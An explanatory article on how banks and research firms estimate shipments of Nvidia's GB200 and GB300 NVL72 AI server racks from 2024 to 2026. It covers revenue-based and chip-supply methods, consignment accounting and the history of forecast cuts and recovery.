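# Estimated shipments of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks, 2024 to 2026

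## What an NVL72 rack is and how its shipments are estimated

An NVL72 rack is a liquid-cooled cabinet in which 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, work as one large machine. Nvidia, the American chip designer, has sold two versions from its Blackwell generation: the GB200 and its successor, the GB300, which uses the Blackwell Ultra chip. Nvidia leaves most of the manufacturing to contract builders called original design manufacturers (ODMs), such as the Taiwanese companies Foxconn (formally Hon Hai), Quanta and Wistron. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Oracle.

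Much of the newest computing power for AI reaches data centers as NVL72 racks, so people often use annual rack shipments as a starting point for estimating how fast that power is growing. There is no official count, so banks and research firms estimate shipments, and they do not all count the same thing.

### The rack

Nvidia's *Hardware*, a guide to its own-brand GB200 rack, lists 18 compute trays. Each tray is a flat server with two Grace CPUs (ordinary processors designed by Nvidia) and four Blackwell GPUs, for a total of 36 CPUs and 72 GPUs. Nine switch trays carry data between the GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Nvidia markets the rack as "a single, massive GPU". The HGX server, the main alternative for Blackwell chips, links only eight GPUs.

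The chip research firm SemiAnalysis analyzed the GB200 rack's design before it shipped. In *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024) counted 5,184 copper cables for the NVLink connections. Optical links would have added about 20 kilowatts to each rack and cost far more. But copper carries signals at these speeds only over short distances, so the GPUs have to sit close together, which concentrates about 120 kilowatts in one rack. By their figures, a rack of ordinary servers draws up to 12 kilowatts, and racks of H100s, Nvidia's previous generation, reach about 40, beyond which air cooling is not enough. In the GB200 rack, liquid runs through metal plates on the CPUs and GPUs, while fans cool the rest. The GB300 version keeps the arrangement of 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, according to Lenovo Press.

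### From chip to running machine

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first uses its advanced packaging process, CoWoS, to join each GPU's silicon dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers then mount two finished GPUs and one CPU on a board, and put two boards in each tray.

The industry numbers the later stages of assembly. GIGABYTE's *Server Manufacturing Levels* defines level 10 (L10) as a complete, tested server, which here means a compute tray. Level 11 (L11) is a full rack with its power, cabling and cooling installed and tested, and level 12 is a cluster of racks that run together. GIGABYTE, a server maker, warns that the exact scope of each level varies between manufacturers. A tray that works alone can still fail when connected to the rest of the rack. ASUS, describing its tests for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, lists the NVLink connections and the rack's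 power delivery among the things that only a full-rack test covers.

Racks still have to be installed after they are delivered, a stage that Wiwynn's *From Design to Live Operation* treats as the "last mile". How long installation takes depends a good deal on the building. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* advertises that the company's standard cluster can be deployed in weeks instead of months. Patel and colleagues judged in 2024 that most data centers could not support a 120-kilowatt rack, so a customer without a suitable building can own racks that it cannot switch on.

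When analysts write that a rack has "shipped", they may mean that its trays have left one factory, that the tested rack has left another, or that the customer has received it. Press reports sometimes use the word loosely for racks already in service. In a year of fast growth, counting racks at a later stage gives a smaller total for the year.

### Estimating from the ODMs' revenue

Bottom-up estimates rely heavily on a Taiwanese disclosure rule. Article 36 of the Securities and Exchange Act requires listed companies there to post each month's revenue before the tenth of the next month, according to Taipei City Government's *List concerning what information Publicly-held companies should announce to the public* (2013). By 9 November 2026, for example, investors knew that Wistron's October revenue was NT$402.6 billion (US$12.2 billion), more than twice that of a year earlier (Lee, *Wistron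 October revenue more than doubles as AI server demand surges*, 2026). There are also few companies to follow, since KGI's *Robust training & agentic AI demand to drive power, thermal, & optical* (2026) estimates that Hon Hai, Quanta and Wistron account for 80–90% of demand.

Revenue can't be converted directly into a number of racks, because the same companies also build laptops, phones and ordinary servers. The bank Morgan Stanley publishes a monthly rack count. In *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in April 2026*, its analysts Kao, Shih and Yen (2026) attributed a 6% fall in Quanta's revenue that month mainly to laptops and left their estimate of Quanta's racks almost unchanged, at about 2,100. Analysts support such judgments with "checks", meaning conversations with the companies and their suppliers. Kao and colleagues cite their checks as the basis of their Hon Hai figure.

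Company statements are of limited use for estimating NVL72 shipments. Foxconn gives no numeric forecasts, but it told investors in May 2026 that its AI rack shipments would more than double that year (Lee, Lee and Blanchard, *Foxconn reports forecast-beating 19% jump in Q1 profit on AI demand*, 2026). In November its chairman, Young Liu, spoke of "high double digit growth" (The Straits Times, *Taiwan's Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness*, 2026). Both statements give growth rates for "AI racks" rather than counts of NVL72s.

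Suppose a hypothetical ODM reports revenue of $6 billion for a month, and interviews suggest that $2 billion of it came from laptops and other servers. That leaves $4 billion for racks, or 1,000 racks at an assumed price of $4 million each. If the other products actually brought in $2.4 billion, the estimate falls to 900. A wrong price would cause a similar error.

The $4 million figure is realistic for a GB300 rack. Morgan Stanley's *Analysis of Rubin rack BOM, component content, and ODM value-added* (2026) estimates that a GB300 rack bought from an ODM costs $3.99 million and that a Vera Rubin rack costs $7.8 million. An analyst who kept dividing by $4 million as production moved to Vera Rubin would count each Vera Rubin rack almost twice.

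A larger distortion comes from consignment. In the usual arrangement, the ODM buys the GPUs and other parts and resells them inside the rack, so its revenue includes their full cost. Under consignment, the customer buys the costly parts itself, and the ODM books only its assembly work as revenue. DIGITIMES reported in August 2024 that Foxconn was already explaining the difference to investors, calling the two arrangements "buy and sell" and "consign". In Morgan Stanley's breakdown, the GPUs make up $2.52 million of the GB300 rack's price, and the ODM itself adds about $108,000 of value.

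Take the same invented ODM, which again ships 1,000 racks, and round those figures:

| Who buys the parts | Rack revenue the ODM books | Racks inferred at $4 million each |
|---|---|---|
| The ODM buys everything | $4 billion | 1,000 |
| The customer buys the GPUs | $1.5 billion | 375 |
| The customer buys all the parts | $108 million | 27 |

Something like this has happened, on a smaller scale. In April 2026 Wiwynn (2026), a server maker affiliated with Wistron, stopped counting as revenue the memory that it procured for certain customers. Its revenue fell 16% from March while its rack shipments rose. (Wiwynn builds many racks around chips other than Nvidia's, but the accounting works the same way.)

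The effect was probably still modest for Nvidia's racks in the spring of 2026. Foxconn told investors in May that ASIC servers in particular, which use chips that cloud companies design for themselves, were moving to consignment. TrendForce's *Foxconn to Boost 2026 Capex by 30%* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese press report that most of Foxconn's ASIC servers were on consignment. Quanta expected some projects to move to consignment in the second half of the year. Morgan Stanley's analysts could not tell what share would move. Analysts can spot the change because the same profit on less revenue raises the ODM's margin. But Taiwanese companies report margins only in their quarterly accounts, generally due within 45 days of the quarter's end, and by then several monthly estimates are already out.

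### Estimating from chip supply

Top-down estimates start with TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, which limits how many GPUs Nvidia can get. The analyst estimates how many wafers TSMC will package for Nvidia and how many working GPUs each will yield, then subtracts the GPUs that will go into HGX servers and other products. Dividing the remainder by 72 gives the number of racks.

In another invented example, TSMC packages 10,000 wafers for Nvidia in a month and gets 15 good GPUs from each, or 150,000 in total. If 70% of them go into NVL72 racks, that is 105,000 GPUs, enough for about 1,460 racks. If 80% do, there are enough for about 1,670 racks, and TSMC's output can't be used to determine which share is right.

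Analysts use the same reasoning for other companies' chips. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 2U Air-Cooled MGX GB200 NVL2 Still Suffers From "Thermal Issues"*, Morgan Stanley noted that Marvell had booked three times as much CoWoS capacity for 2025 as for 2024, and inferred that output of Trainium 2, Amazon's AI chip, could double to 400,000. KGI bases its forecast for racks of Google's chips on growth in chip supply.

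A figure reached this way is closer to an upper limit than a count of shipments, because it is the number of racks the GPUs could fill. The GPUs may sit in a warehouse until there are trays for them or a rack that passes its tests. The two methods should give similar figures, after a delay, when chips are the bottleneck, but if assembly is the bottleneck, the top-down figure will be too high and the ODMs' revenue is the better guide.

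Each Blackwell or Rubin GPU contains two dies, so dividing a number of dies by 72 gives twice the actual number of racks. For a time Nvidia called the Vera Rubin rack "NVL144", after its dies, and Morgan Stanley's analysts use both that name and "NVL72" in a single note.

### Why totals do not match

Early forecasts mixed racks of different sizes. Nvidia also planned a half-rack, the NVL36, with 36 GPUs, which customers could join in pairs to spread the heat over two cabinets. Patel and colleagues expected most GB200 buyers to choose the pairs. In September 2024 Morgan Stanley estimated 60,000 to 70,000 GB200 units a year, and Longport's *Morgan Stanley* describes the product as coming in both sizes. If every unit were an NVL36, 60,000 of them would hold only as many GPUs as 30,000 NVL72 racks. The bank's later charts avoid this problem by counting "NVL72-equivalent" racks.

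Wistron's contribution to Morgan Stanley's count consists of L10 compute trays, which Kao and colleagues convert into rack equivalents at 18 trays to a rack. They believe that actual deliveries to customers are probably lower than their numbers, because the count includes Wistron's trays without allowing for the time it takes to assemble and test the racks.

The size of the overcount depends on the period. For April 2026 they estimate that Wistron shipped 1,300 to 1,400 rack equivalents, out of about 8,300 for all manufacturers. Even if none of those trays had yet become a rack, the month's total would fall by only about a sixth. Over a full year the error should be smaller still, because a delay only moves racks from one month to the next. In another invented example, a tray takes one month to become a tested rack, and Wistron ships 500 rack equivalents in one December and 1,400 in the next.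 The count for the second year is then too high by 900, the difference between the two Decembers. The caveat therefore matters most for single months and years of steep growth. It does not cover the time that finished racks from Hon Hai or Quanta spend in transit or waiting for power.

Some totals for 2026 also include the first Vera Rubin racks, which are due at the end of that year. KGI's figure counts 5,000 to 10,000 of them in the fourth quarter along with the Blackwell racks, whereas Morgan Stanley's forecast covers only the GB200 and GB300. *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates; NVL72 Output Value to Exceed US$710 Billion* (2026), a release from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, also combines the generations, but it gives growth rates and a dollar value, not a number of racks.

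Morgan Stanley forecasts shipments by calendar year. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is named for the year in which it ends, so its fiscal 2026 covers almost the same months as calendar 2025. Confusing fiscal and calendar years is a serious mistake because shipments are doubling from one year to the next.

### Who makes the estimates

Most published figures come from a few sources. Morgan Stanley, the Japanese bank Nomura and the Taiwanese broker KGI write for investors, as does Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst best known for predictions about Apple's suppliers. TrendForce and DigiTimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper with a research arm, sell their work mainly to the industry.

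The brokers have interests in the companies they count, and disclose them in general terms. Morgan Stanley warns investors of a possible conflict of interest because it does, and seeks to do, business with the companies in its research. KGI states that its group may provide services to the companies it discusses and may hold their shares, though its analysts declare no financial interest of their own. The rack counts also support investment advice, and Kao and colleagues' monthly note opens by ranking the three big ODMs as investments. None of this shows that the counts are biased. A broker with a reputation for counting badly would lose clients, and Morgan Stanley volunteered the caveat about Wistron's trays. But a reader outside the bank cannot audit the checks behind its count. Agreement between brokers is also weaker evidence than it looks, since they all read the same monthly revenue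 figures and probably question many of the same suppliers.

Banks send their notes to clients, so most readers see only press summaries or unofficial copies, and details get lost. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple next year?* (2025) reports one of Morgan Stanley's monthly counts but uses both "production" and "shipment" without explaining whether they differ. TrendForce's news desk works separately from its researchers and often relays other outlets' reports, so articles on its website do not always give TrendForce's own estimates. An online copy of Morgan Stanley's May 2026 note is missing part of a sentence, so it appears to give Wiwynn's April revenue of NT$82.7 billion as Wistron's. Using that figure in a bottom-up estimate for Wistron would give far too few racks.

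## From March 2024 to early 2025: forecasts for 2025 fall by more than half

Nvidia announced the GB200 in March 2024, and by May analysts were forecasting its 2025 shipments, months before volume production began. The highest forecasts reached 80,000 racks. By February 2025, the main forecasts were between 20,000 and 35,000. Part of the drop probably came from counting full racks instead of half-racks. The rest came from a production delay, as manufacturers struggled to turn the available GPUs into working racks.

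### How the forecasts moved

Morgan Stanley's first estimates were in chips. In May 2024, Zhang reported in *Morgan Stanley reveals new information about NVIDIA GB200* that the bank expected about 420,000 GB200 "superchips" in the second half of 2024 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2025. An NVL72 holds 36 superchips, each with one Grace CPU and two Blackwell GPUs, so the 2025 output would have filled 42,000 to 56,000 racks if all of it had gone into NVL72s. This was an upper limit, because the bank based its estimates on CoWoS capacity.

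The Taiwanese press published forecasts measured in racks at about the same time. TweakTown relayed one such forecast of 40,000 cabinets in 2025, of which about 10,000 would be NVL72s. If the rest were NVL36 half-racks, the total would equal 25,000 full racks.

Morgan Stanley's much larger estimate of 60,000 to 70,000 units was public by 26 July, when TrendForce's news desk reported it in *GB200 AI Servers Generate USD 210 Billion Annual Revenue* (2024). Longport reported the same figure in September. According to TweakTown, the bank assumed that the NVL36, a half-rack, would sell best, so the estimate could mean as few as 30,000 to 35,000 full racks. The $210 billion in the headline is 70,000 units multiplied by $3 million, the price of a full rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners could charge up to $3 million per Blackwell server* put the NVL36 at about $2 million, and at that price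 70,000 half-racks would bring in $140 billion.

TrendForce's *NVIDIA Blackwell's High Power Consumption Drives Cooling Demands*, published on 30 July 2024, forecast 60,000 NVL36 racks containing 2.1 to 2.2 million GPUs, equivalent to about 30,000 NVL72 racks.

Customers then moved toward the larger version. In October, Ming-Chi Kuo wrote that Microsoft had raised its orders for the fourth quarter of 2024 from 300–500 racks, mainly NVL36s, to 1,400–1,500, about 70% of them NVL72s, according to a repost in moomoo's *GB200 order update*. By 17 December, TrendForce expected the NVL72 to account for up to 80% of GB200 deployments in 2025 (*GB200 Rack Supply Chain Requires Further Optimization*, 2024). An analyst whose GPU forecast had not changed since July would by then have forecast far fewer racks.

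TrendForce also expected shipments to peak later, in the second and third quarters of 2025, a delay it had first announced on 6 December in *NVIDIA GB200 Racks May Delay in Shipment* (2024).

The best-known cut came on 13 January 2025, when Kuo forecast 25,000 to 35,000 NVL72s for the year. Wallstreetcn's *Tianfeng Securities Guo Mingqi* (2025), which uses another spelling of Kuo's name, reports that Kuo compared this with the 50,000 to 80,000 expected "during the most optimistic market sentiment last year". Kuo did not attribute the higher range to any forecaster, and it is unclear whether it included half-racks.

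Tom's Hardware's *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025* credits the cut to unnamed analysts in DigiTimes, but both ranges and the expectation of volume shipments from the second quarter are identical to Kuo's. This is almost certainly Kuo's estimate repeated rather than independent confirmation.

Kuo expected mass shipments of the GB200 in the second quarter of 2025 and of the GB300 in the first half of 2026. Both dates appear in the body of Wallstreetcn's article and in Barchart, which quotes from Kuo's blog. Wallstreetcn's introduction mistakenly gives the first half of 2026 for the GB200.

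Morgan Stanley also lowered its forecast around the Lunar New Year of 2025, from 30,000–35,000 NVL72s to 20,000–25,000, according to a translated summary on SemiWiki. The summary said the bank thought the total could fall below 20,000 in a bad case. The earlier range was half the 60,000–70,000 units in the July 2024 forecast, which suggests that the bank had already switched to counting full racks without expecting fewer GPUs, and that its real cut was about a third.

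HSBC made a smaller cut. Saleem reported in February, in *Here Is What Wall Street Analysts Are Forecasting About NVIDIA’s GB200, B200*, that the bank's analyst Frank Lee had lowered his forecast for Nvidia's fiscal 2026 (roughly calendar 2025) from 35,000 racks to 30,000. The lowest figure, 15,000 GB200 racks for the year, came from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times and was relayed by TweakTown in *NVIDIA's next-gen GB300 AI server mass production might not happen until 2026*.

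| Date | Forecaster | Forecast for 2025 | Approximate number of full NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 2024 | Taiwanese press | 40,000 cabinets, about 10,000 of them NVL72s | 25,000 |
| July 2024 | Morgan Stanley | 60,000–70,000, mainly NVL36s | 30,000–35,000 or more |
| July 2024 | TrendForce | 60,000 NVL36s | 30,000 |
| December 2024 | TrendForce | Peak moved to second and third quarters | No total given |
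| 13 January 2025 | Kuo | 25,000–35,000 | 25,000–35,000 |
| Around Lunar New Year 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 20,000–25,000, cut from 30,000–35,000 | 20,000–25,000 |
| February 2025 | HSBC | 30,000, cut from 35,000 | 30,000 |
| About spring 2025 | Commercial Times | 15,000 | 15,000 |

### How many racks shipped in 2024

Very few GB200 racks shipped in 2024. Focus Taiwan reported that Foxconn had insisted in August that it would start shipping GB200 servers in the fourth quarter as scheduled. Taiwan News later reported the company as saying that limited shipments had begun in December and that it expected mass production from late January.

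None of the main forecasters seems to have published a rack total for 2024. Their figures were for chips or orders, and they varied widely. In September, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to produce 450,000 Blackwell chips in the fourth quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expected to produce 450,000 Blackwell AI GPUs in Q4*. A month later, Kuo expected shipments of 150,000 to 200,000. That would be enough for 2,100 to 2,800 NVL72s, but some of the chips went into other servers and others were not installed in racks right away.

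Shipments in early 2025 are a better guide to the 2024 total. Morgan Stanley later estimated that Hon Hai, Quanta and Wistron shipped about 1,000 GB200 racks in the first quarter of 2025, as reported in TipRanks' *‘Stay Long and Strong,’ Says Morgan Stanley About Nvidia Stock*. Shipments in December, when production had barely begun, were presumably well below that quarter's monthly average of over 300. The 2024 total was therefore probably a few hundred racks at most, which is negligible compared with any of the forecasts for 2025.

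### What held up the racks

According to Kuo, the date for mass production slipped from September 2024 to December, then to the first quarter of 2025 and then to the second. Such delays reduce a calendar year's shipments even if no customer cancels. A hypothetical plan to ship 5,000 racks a month throughout 2025 would total 60,000. Starting in mid-May at the same monthly rate would reduce that to 37,500.

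The problem in mid-2024 was a shortage of working GPUs. Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, traced it to CoWoS-L, a new version of TSMC's packaging process. The two dies in each Blackwell GPU exchange data through silicon bridges embedded in the layer beneath them. TSMC has to place these bridges very precisely, and the package can warp when heated because the silicon and the material around it expand by different amounts. Each defective package means one fewer GPU for racks that need 72 each. TSMC was also short of CoWoS-L capacity and was still converting older production lines.

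There is good evidence that this problem existed. TrendForce (2024) relayed a report by the news site The Information of a one-quarter delay, which Taiwanese press sources blamed on packaging yields (the share of packages that work). Zhitong's *JPMorgan Chase* (2024), which despite its title summarizes a Morgan Stanley note, also describes the yield as low and unstable. Patel and colleagues passed on rumors that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the top metal layers of the die, but Morgan Stanley saw no need for a significant redesign.

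The problem did not last long enough to explain the cuts of early 2025. In September, the Taipei journalist Tim Culpan reported in Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* that Nvidia and TSMC had fixed it and that the first racks would be only about a month late. In December, when TrendForce pushed back its forecast for the peak in rack shipments, it said chip production was going largely as expected.

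TrendForce attributed the December delay partly to the rack's high-speed connections. Later that month, SemiAnalysis listed "backplane issues" among the causes of Blackwell's delays, in *Nvidia's Christmas Present* (2024). The backplane is the set of connectors and cables at the back of the rack that joins the compute trays to the switch trays. A bad connection there can cut a GPU off from the other 71, or cause errors that appear only when the whole rack is running. Technicians then have to find the fault among more than 5,000 cables, repair it and test the rack again. An HGX server has only eight GPUs to connect, so fewer connections can fail and each repair holds up less equipment.

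This explanation fits the timing, since such faults would delay racks even with plenty of chips. But none of these sources gave a failure rate, so the number of racks they delayed is unknown.

A rack that overheats under full load fails its tests. A leak can ruin the electronics, so the manufacturer has to repair it and test the rack again. As early as August 2024, Patel and colleagues reported overheating, and water leaking from the quick disconnects, the couplings through which coolant enters and leaves a tray. They considered most of these problems minor at the time and did not blame them for the lower volumes.

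In January, TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks Reportedly Overheat, Major Clients Cut Orders* (2025) relayed a report from The Information that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had scaled back orders because of overheating and faulty connections between chips. Suitable cooling equipment was also scarce. TrendForce estimated that a rack produced 140 kilowatts of heat, while the cooling units designed to stand beside it could remove only 60 to 80 kilowatts.

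Taiwanese manufacturers dismissed the overheating reports as speculation and said production was on schedule, according to Wccftech's *Taiwanese Server Manufacturers Deny Overheating Issues with NVIDIA’s GB200 AI Servers*. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and a company can meet its schedule for first shipments, as Foxconn did in December, while mass production runs months late. Microsoft's plans are better evidence. Kuo reported in October that Microsoft would put its first GB200s in cool places, such as Washington state, Quebec City and Helsinki, in case there was not enough time to perfect the cooling. Cooling was clearly a real problem, but here too nobody published how many racks were affected.

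In March 2025 TrendForce (2025) was still reporting that the supply chain needed extra time for testing and qualification, which means proving that a new design is fit to ship. This is only partly a separate cause, because testing is also how manufacturers discover bad connections and leaks. Saleem quotes the KeyBanc analyst John Vinh on "lower initial manufacturing yields" for the racks, meaning that too few passed. Anonymous supply-chain sources in the Commercial Times report described customers having to join in the testing, installations that took five to seven working days, and frequent crashes. Their account agrees with TrendForce's and KeyBanc's.

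Kuo's more general explanation was that Nvidia had allowed too little time. A server that depends on major new technology normally takes one and a half to two years from the start of the project to mass shipments. Nvidia started on the NVL72 in the fourth quarter of 2023, so mass shipments would normally have begun in the second quarter of 2025 at the earliest. The original target of September 2024 allowed less than a year. This is probably the best single explanation, because it accounts for a long delay even if no one fault was severe.

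### Supply or demand

Kuo wrote that the problem lay with supply. Morgan Stanley instead attributed its cut to slower growth in Microsoft's capital spending and to Microsoft's comments about more efficient AI models, which might reduce the need for hardware. Its view partly overlapped with Kuo's, because it also called networking and power the main bottlenecks for the GB200 and warned that they would take time to resolve.

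In spring 2024, Kuo warned that customers doubted the return on further spending on AI computing and feared losing bargaining power to Nvidia, according to the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. By October, Kuo had seen Microsoft's orders triple or quadruple.

Microsoft's orders for the fourth quarter of 2024 came to about 1,200 to 1,300 full racks, with half-racks converted. That is more than Morgan Stanley thinks the three big ODMs shipped to all their customers in the following quarter. The comparison is rough, but even if Foxconn filled a few hundred of Microsoft's orders in December, production was far behind orders.

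The Information reported in January that customers were cutting their orders because the racks did not work properly. Vinh believed that customers were postponing GB200 orders and buying HGX servers with Blackwell GPUs in the meantime, and HSBC expected higher sales of B200 GPUs to make up for the slow start of the racks. If they were right, customers still wanted computing power.

Rick Schafer of the investment bank Oppenheimer, also quoted by Saleem, expected the hyperscalers' capital spending to rise 40% in 2025, to more than $300 billion. But Morgan Stanley worried that annual growth in cloud spending could slow to single digits at the end of the year.

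Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said in March 2025 that the company had not seen demand from cloud providers slow down, according to SME Channels' *Foxconn Expects Strong Q1 Revenue Despite Q4 Profit Miss*. Foxconn also forecast that its AI server revenue for that quarter would more than double from a year earlier (Taipei Times, 2025). The forecast is stronger evidence than Liu's statement, because he had every reason to sound confident, while Foxconn must have known most of the quarter's result with only two weeks left. But the forecast covers all AI servers, so it is evidence of demand for AI hardware in general and not for the NVL72 in particular.

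Tristan Gerra, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, noted that a lack of electricity and space in data centers had also limited early GB200 shipments. This constraint is hard to classify as a problem of supply or demand, because customers without enough power or space still want the racks but have reason to delay taking them, which looks like weak demand to manufacturers.

The evidence favors Kuo's account for the first months of 2025. Weak demand could have become the main limit on shipments only after the factories had caught up with their orders, and in February they were still far behind.

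## From spring 2025 to late 2026: output recovers and forecasts for 2026 diverge

The factories began to catch up in spring 2025. By Morgan Stanley's count, monthly output rose from about 2,500 racks in June 2025 to 8,300 in April 2026, and the 2025 total exceeded the reduced forecast the bank had made early that year. Forecasts for 2026 vary much more, from about 60,000 to 80,000 racks. The actual gap is wider because the highest forecast leaves out Vera Rubin racks.

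### How production recovered

In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Foxconn, Inventec, Dell and Wistron had made "a series of breakthroughs" and that GB200 shipments had started at the end of the first quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. That start date evidently excludes Foxconn's few racks in December. The problems were the familiar ones of overheating, leaks and bad connections between chips, along with software bugs.

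Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Resolves Technical Issues with Blackwell Rack, Ramps Up Shipments*, published on 28 May, cites an anonymous employee of one supplier, who said that internal tests had revealed the fault in the connections and that the supplier and Nvidia had fixed it two to three months earlier. That would be late February or March, soon after the main forecasters cut their estimates. The employee had reason to reassure customers, but later output supports the claim. Morgan Stanley's estimate for June alone is two and a half times its estimate for the whole first quarter.

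Nvidia also took less risk with the GB300. It went back to the GB200's board design, Bianca, and left a newer one, Cordelia, for later servers, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues*. Zuhair (2025), in *NVIDIA's 'Blackwell Ultra' GB300 AI Servers to Lead the AI Infrastructure Race*, credits the decision to keep Bianca with helping suppliers raise their yields. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the GB300 had the same footprint and electrical and mechanical specifications as the GB200 (NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025)).

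### The switch to GB300 and the July dip

Output still fell during the changeover. Morgan Stanley's *Why did GB200 NVL72 rack shipments fall in July?* (2025) estimates that Hon Hai, Quanta and Wistron together shipped about 2,500 racks in June and 2,000 in July.

The most likely reason is that factories were switching to the GB300. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, Kress said that factories had converted in late July and early August and that production was "back at full speed", which implies that it had slowed. Kress also called the transition "seamless", which describes the change in design more accurately than it describes July's output. In *Nvidia's server rack transition delays revenue growth*, Lee and Hsiao also described a slowdown in July and August and expected growth to resume in September. The missing 500 racks equal about six days of June's output,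 so a week's pause at the end of July would explain them.

The GB300 then took over quickly. It brought in two-thirds of Nvidia's Blackwell revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings calls. Tu's DigiTimes article *Nvidia GB300 drives AI server boom* dates the change slightly later, describing the GB300 as becoming the mainstream product in the first quarter of 2026. Both can be right, because Nvidia sells the chips before the ODMs ship the finished racks.

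### Monthly output and Nvidia's weekly figures

Morgan Stanley's monthly estimates show a steep recovery. The October and March figures below are calculated from the percentage changes the bank gave for the months that followed.

| Month | Estimated racks | Manufacturers counted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2,500 | Hon Hai, Quanta and Wistron |
| July 2025 | 2,000 | Hon Hai, Quanta and Wistron |
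| October 2025 | 4,300 | Apparently all |
| November 2025 | 5,500 | Apparently all |
| March 2026 | 8,600 | All |
| April 2026 | 8,300 | All |

Kao and colleagues estimate that in April 2026 Hon Hai shipped about 3,700 racks, Quanta 2,100 and Wistron the equivalent of 1,300 to 1,400. That leaves 1,100 to 1,200 for Wiwynn and the others. The three largest manufacturers made about 86% of the total, within KGI's 80–90% range for them. On a like-for-like basis, their output had nearly tripled since June 2025.

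The first of Nvidia's two weekly figures can't be right as worded. On 28 May 2025 Kress said that major hyperscalers were "each deploying nearly 1,000 NVL72 racks" a week. With four such customers, that would be about 17,000 racks a month, seven times Morgan Stanley's estimate of what the three big ODMs shipped in June. Even one customer deploying at that rate would be hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. At $3.1 million a rack, 1,000 racks a week comes to about $40 billion a quarter, and Nvidia had just reported $39 billion for its entire data center business. On the same call, Kress said Microsoft had so far deployed "tens of thousands" of Blackwell GPUs, but 1,000 racks a week would have given it 72,000 every week.

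The figure makes more sense as a total for all the hyperscalers. In August, Kress put total production at about 1,000 racks a week, without the word "each". That is about 4,300 a month, still twice Morgan Stanley's estimate for July, and the bank's count did not reach that level until October. Part of the difference is that Kress was describing the pace at the end of August, after the changeover, and the July estimate covers only three manufacturers. Nvidia may also count racks at an earlier stage of assembly. Multiplying either weekly figure by 52 would give a total far too high for 2025, because production ran at that pace for only the last few months of the year.

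### Totals for 2025

In early November 2025, Morgan Stanley expected about 28,000 racks for the year, according to Longport. In December it cut this to 27,300, a change that its *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in November* (2025) attributes mainly to a new fourth-quarter forecast for Quanta. By May 2026 the bank put the 2025 total at about 29,000, 6% above its December estimate. Either December went better than expected or the bank revised earlier months upward.

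KGI's total is 25,000, so the published totals differ by up to 16%, which is small compared with the errors of 2024. Wistron's unassembled trays could account for some, though probably not most, of the 4,000-rack difference between Morgan Stanley's and KGI's totals. JPMorgan had forecast 25,000 to 30,000 "NVL72-class" racks for 2025, as 彭 reported for 鉅亨網.

Morgan Stanley's final count is 16% above the top of the 20,000–25,000 range it forecast early in 2025, while KGI's count is at the top of that range. Kuo's forecast of 25,000 to 35,000 includes both counts, and HSBC's forecast of 30,000 was the closest single number to Morgan Stanley's count.

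Most of the racks came late in 2025. Manufacturers produced about 9,800 in October and November, a third of Morgan Stanley's total for the year. Many of the racks counted for 2025 therefore cannot have been in productive use until 2026.

### Forecasts for 2026

| Forecaster and date | 2026 forecast | Does it include Vera Rubin? |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2025 | 50,000–60,000 | Probably |
| Morgan Stanley, November 2025 | At least 60,000 | Apparently |
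| Morgan Stanley, December 2025 | 70,000–80,000 | Unclear |
| Morgan Stanley, May 2026 | 70,000–80,000 | No |
| KGI, July 2026 | 65,000–70,000 | Yes, 5,000–10,000 |
| Nomura, November 2026 | 60,000, cut from 62,000 | Almost certainly |

Morgan Stanley's forecast rose by 10,000 racks in a month. Wallstreetcn attributes the increase to confidence in the supply chain's capacity. The bank may also have changed what it was counting. Longport's account links the November forecast to the launch of Vera Rubin, which the May 2026 note does not mention.

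If the May range is for Blackwell alone, Morgan Stanley expects 5,000 to 25,000 more Blackwell racks than KGI, whose forecast without Vera Rubin racks is between 55,000 and 65,000.

The English edition of KGI's July report forecasts 65,000–70,000 racks for 2026 and 60,000–70,000 Vera Rubin racks for 2027. The Chinese edition, *訓練與代理型 AI 需求強勁將帶動電源、散熱、光通升級* (2026), gives the two ranges in the opposite order. Someone probably swapped them by mistake in one of the editions.

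Some press figures for the GB300 probably describe all Blackwell racks. Zuhair gives an estimate of up to 60,000 GB300 racks in 2026 and cites a Taiwanese newspaper's forecast that GB300 shipments would grow by 129%. Together these imply about 26,000 GB300 racks in 2025, which is roughly the total that other estimates give for the GB200 and GB300 combined.

The forecasts also differ about the present. Manufacturers made about 16,900 racks in March and April 2026, by Morgan Stanley's count. If the total for the year is Nomura's 60,000, the other ten months must average 4,300, about half of April's rate. Wistron's trays are too small a share of Morgan Stanley's count to explain the difference. Nomura must either count racks at a later stage, such as delivery, or believe that the factories are making far fewer.

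Morgan Stanley's monthly count is also higher than its own annual forecast implies. If output had stayed at April's level, it would have totaled 83,000 racks from March to December alone, more than the top of the bank's range for the whole year. The bank may expect Blackwell output to decline once the production lines switch to Vera Rubin, or it may have been slow to raise a forecast it made in December.

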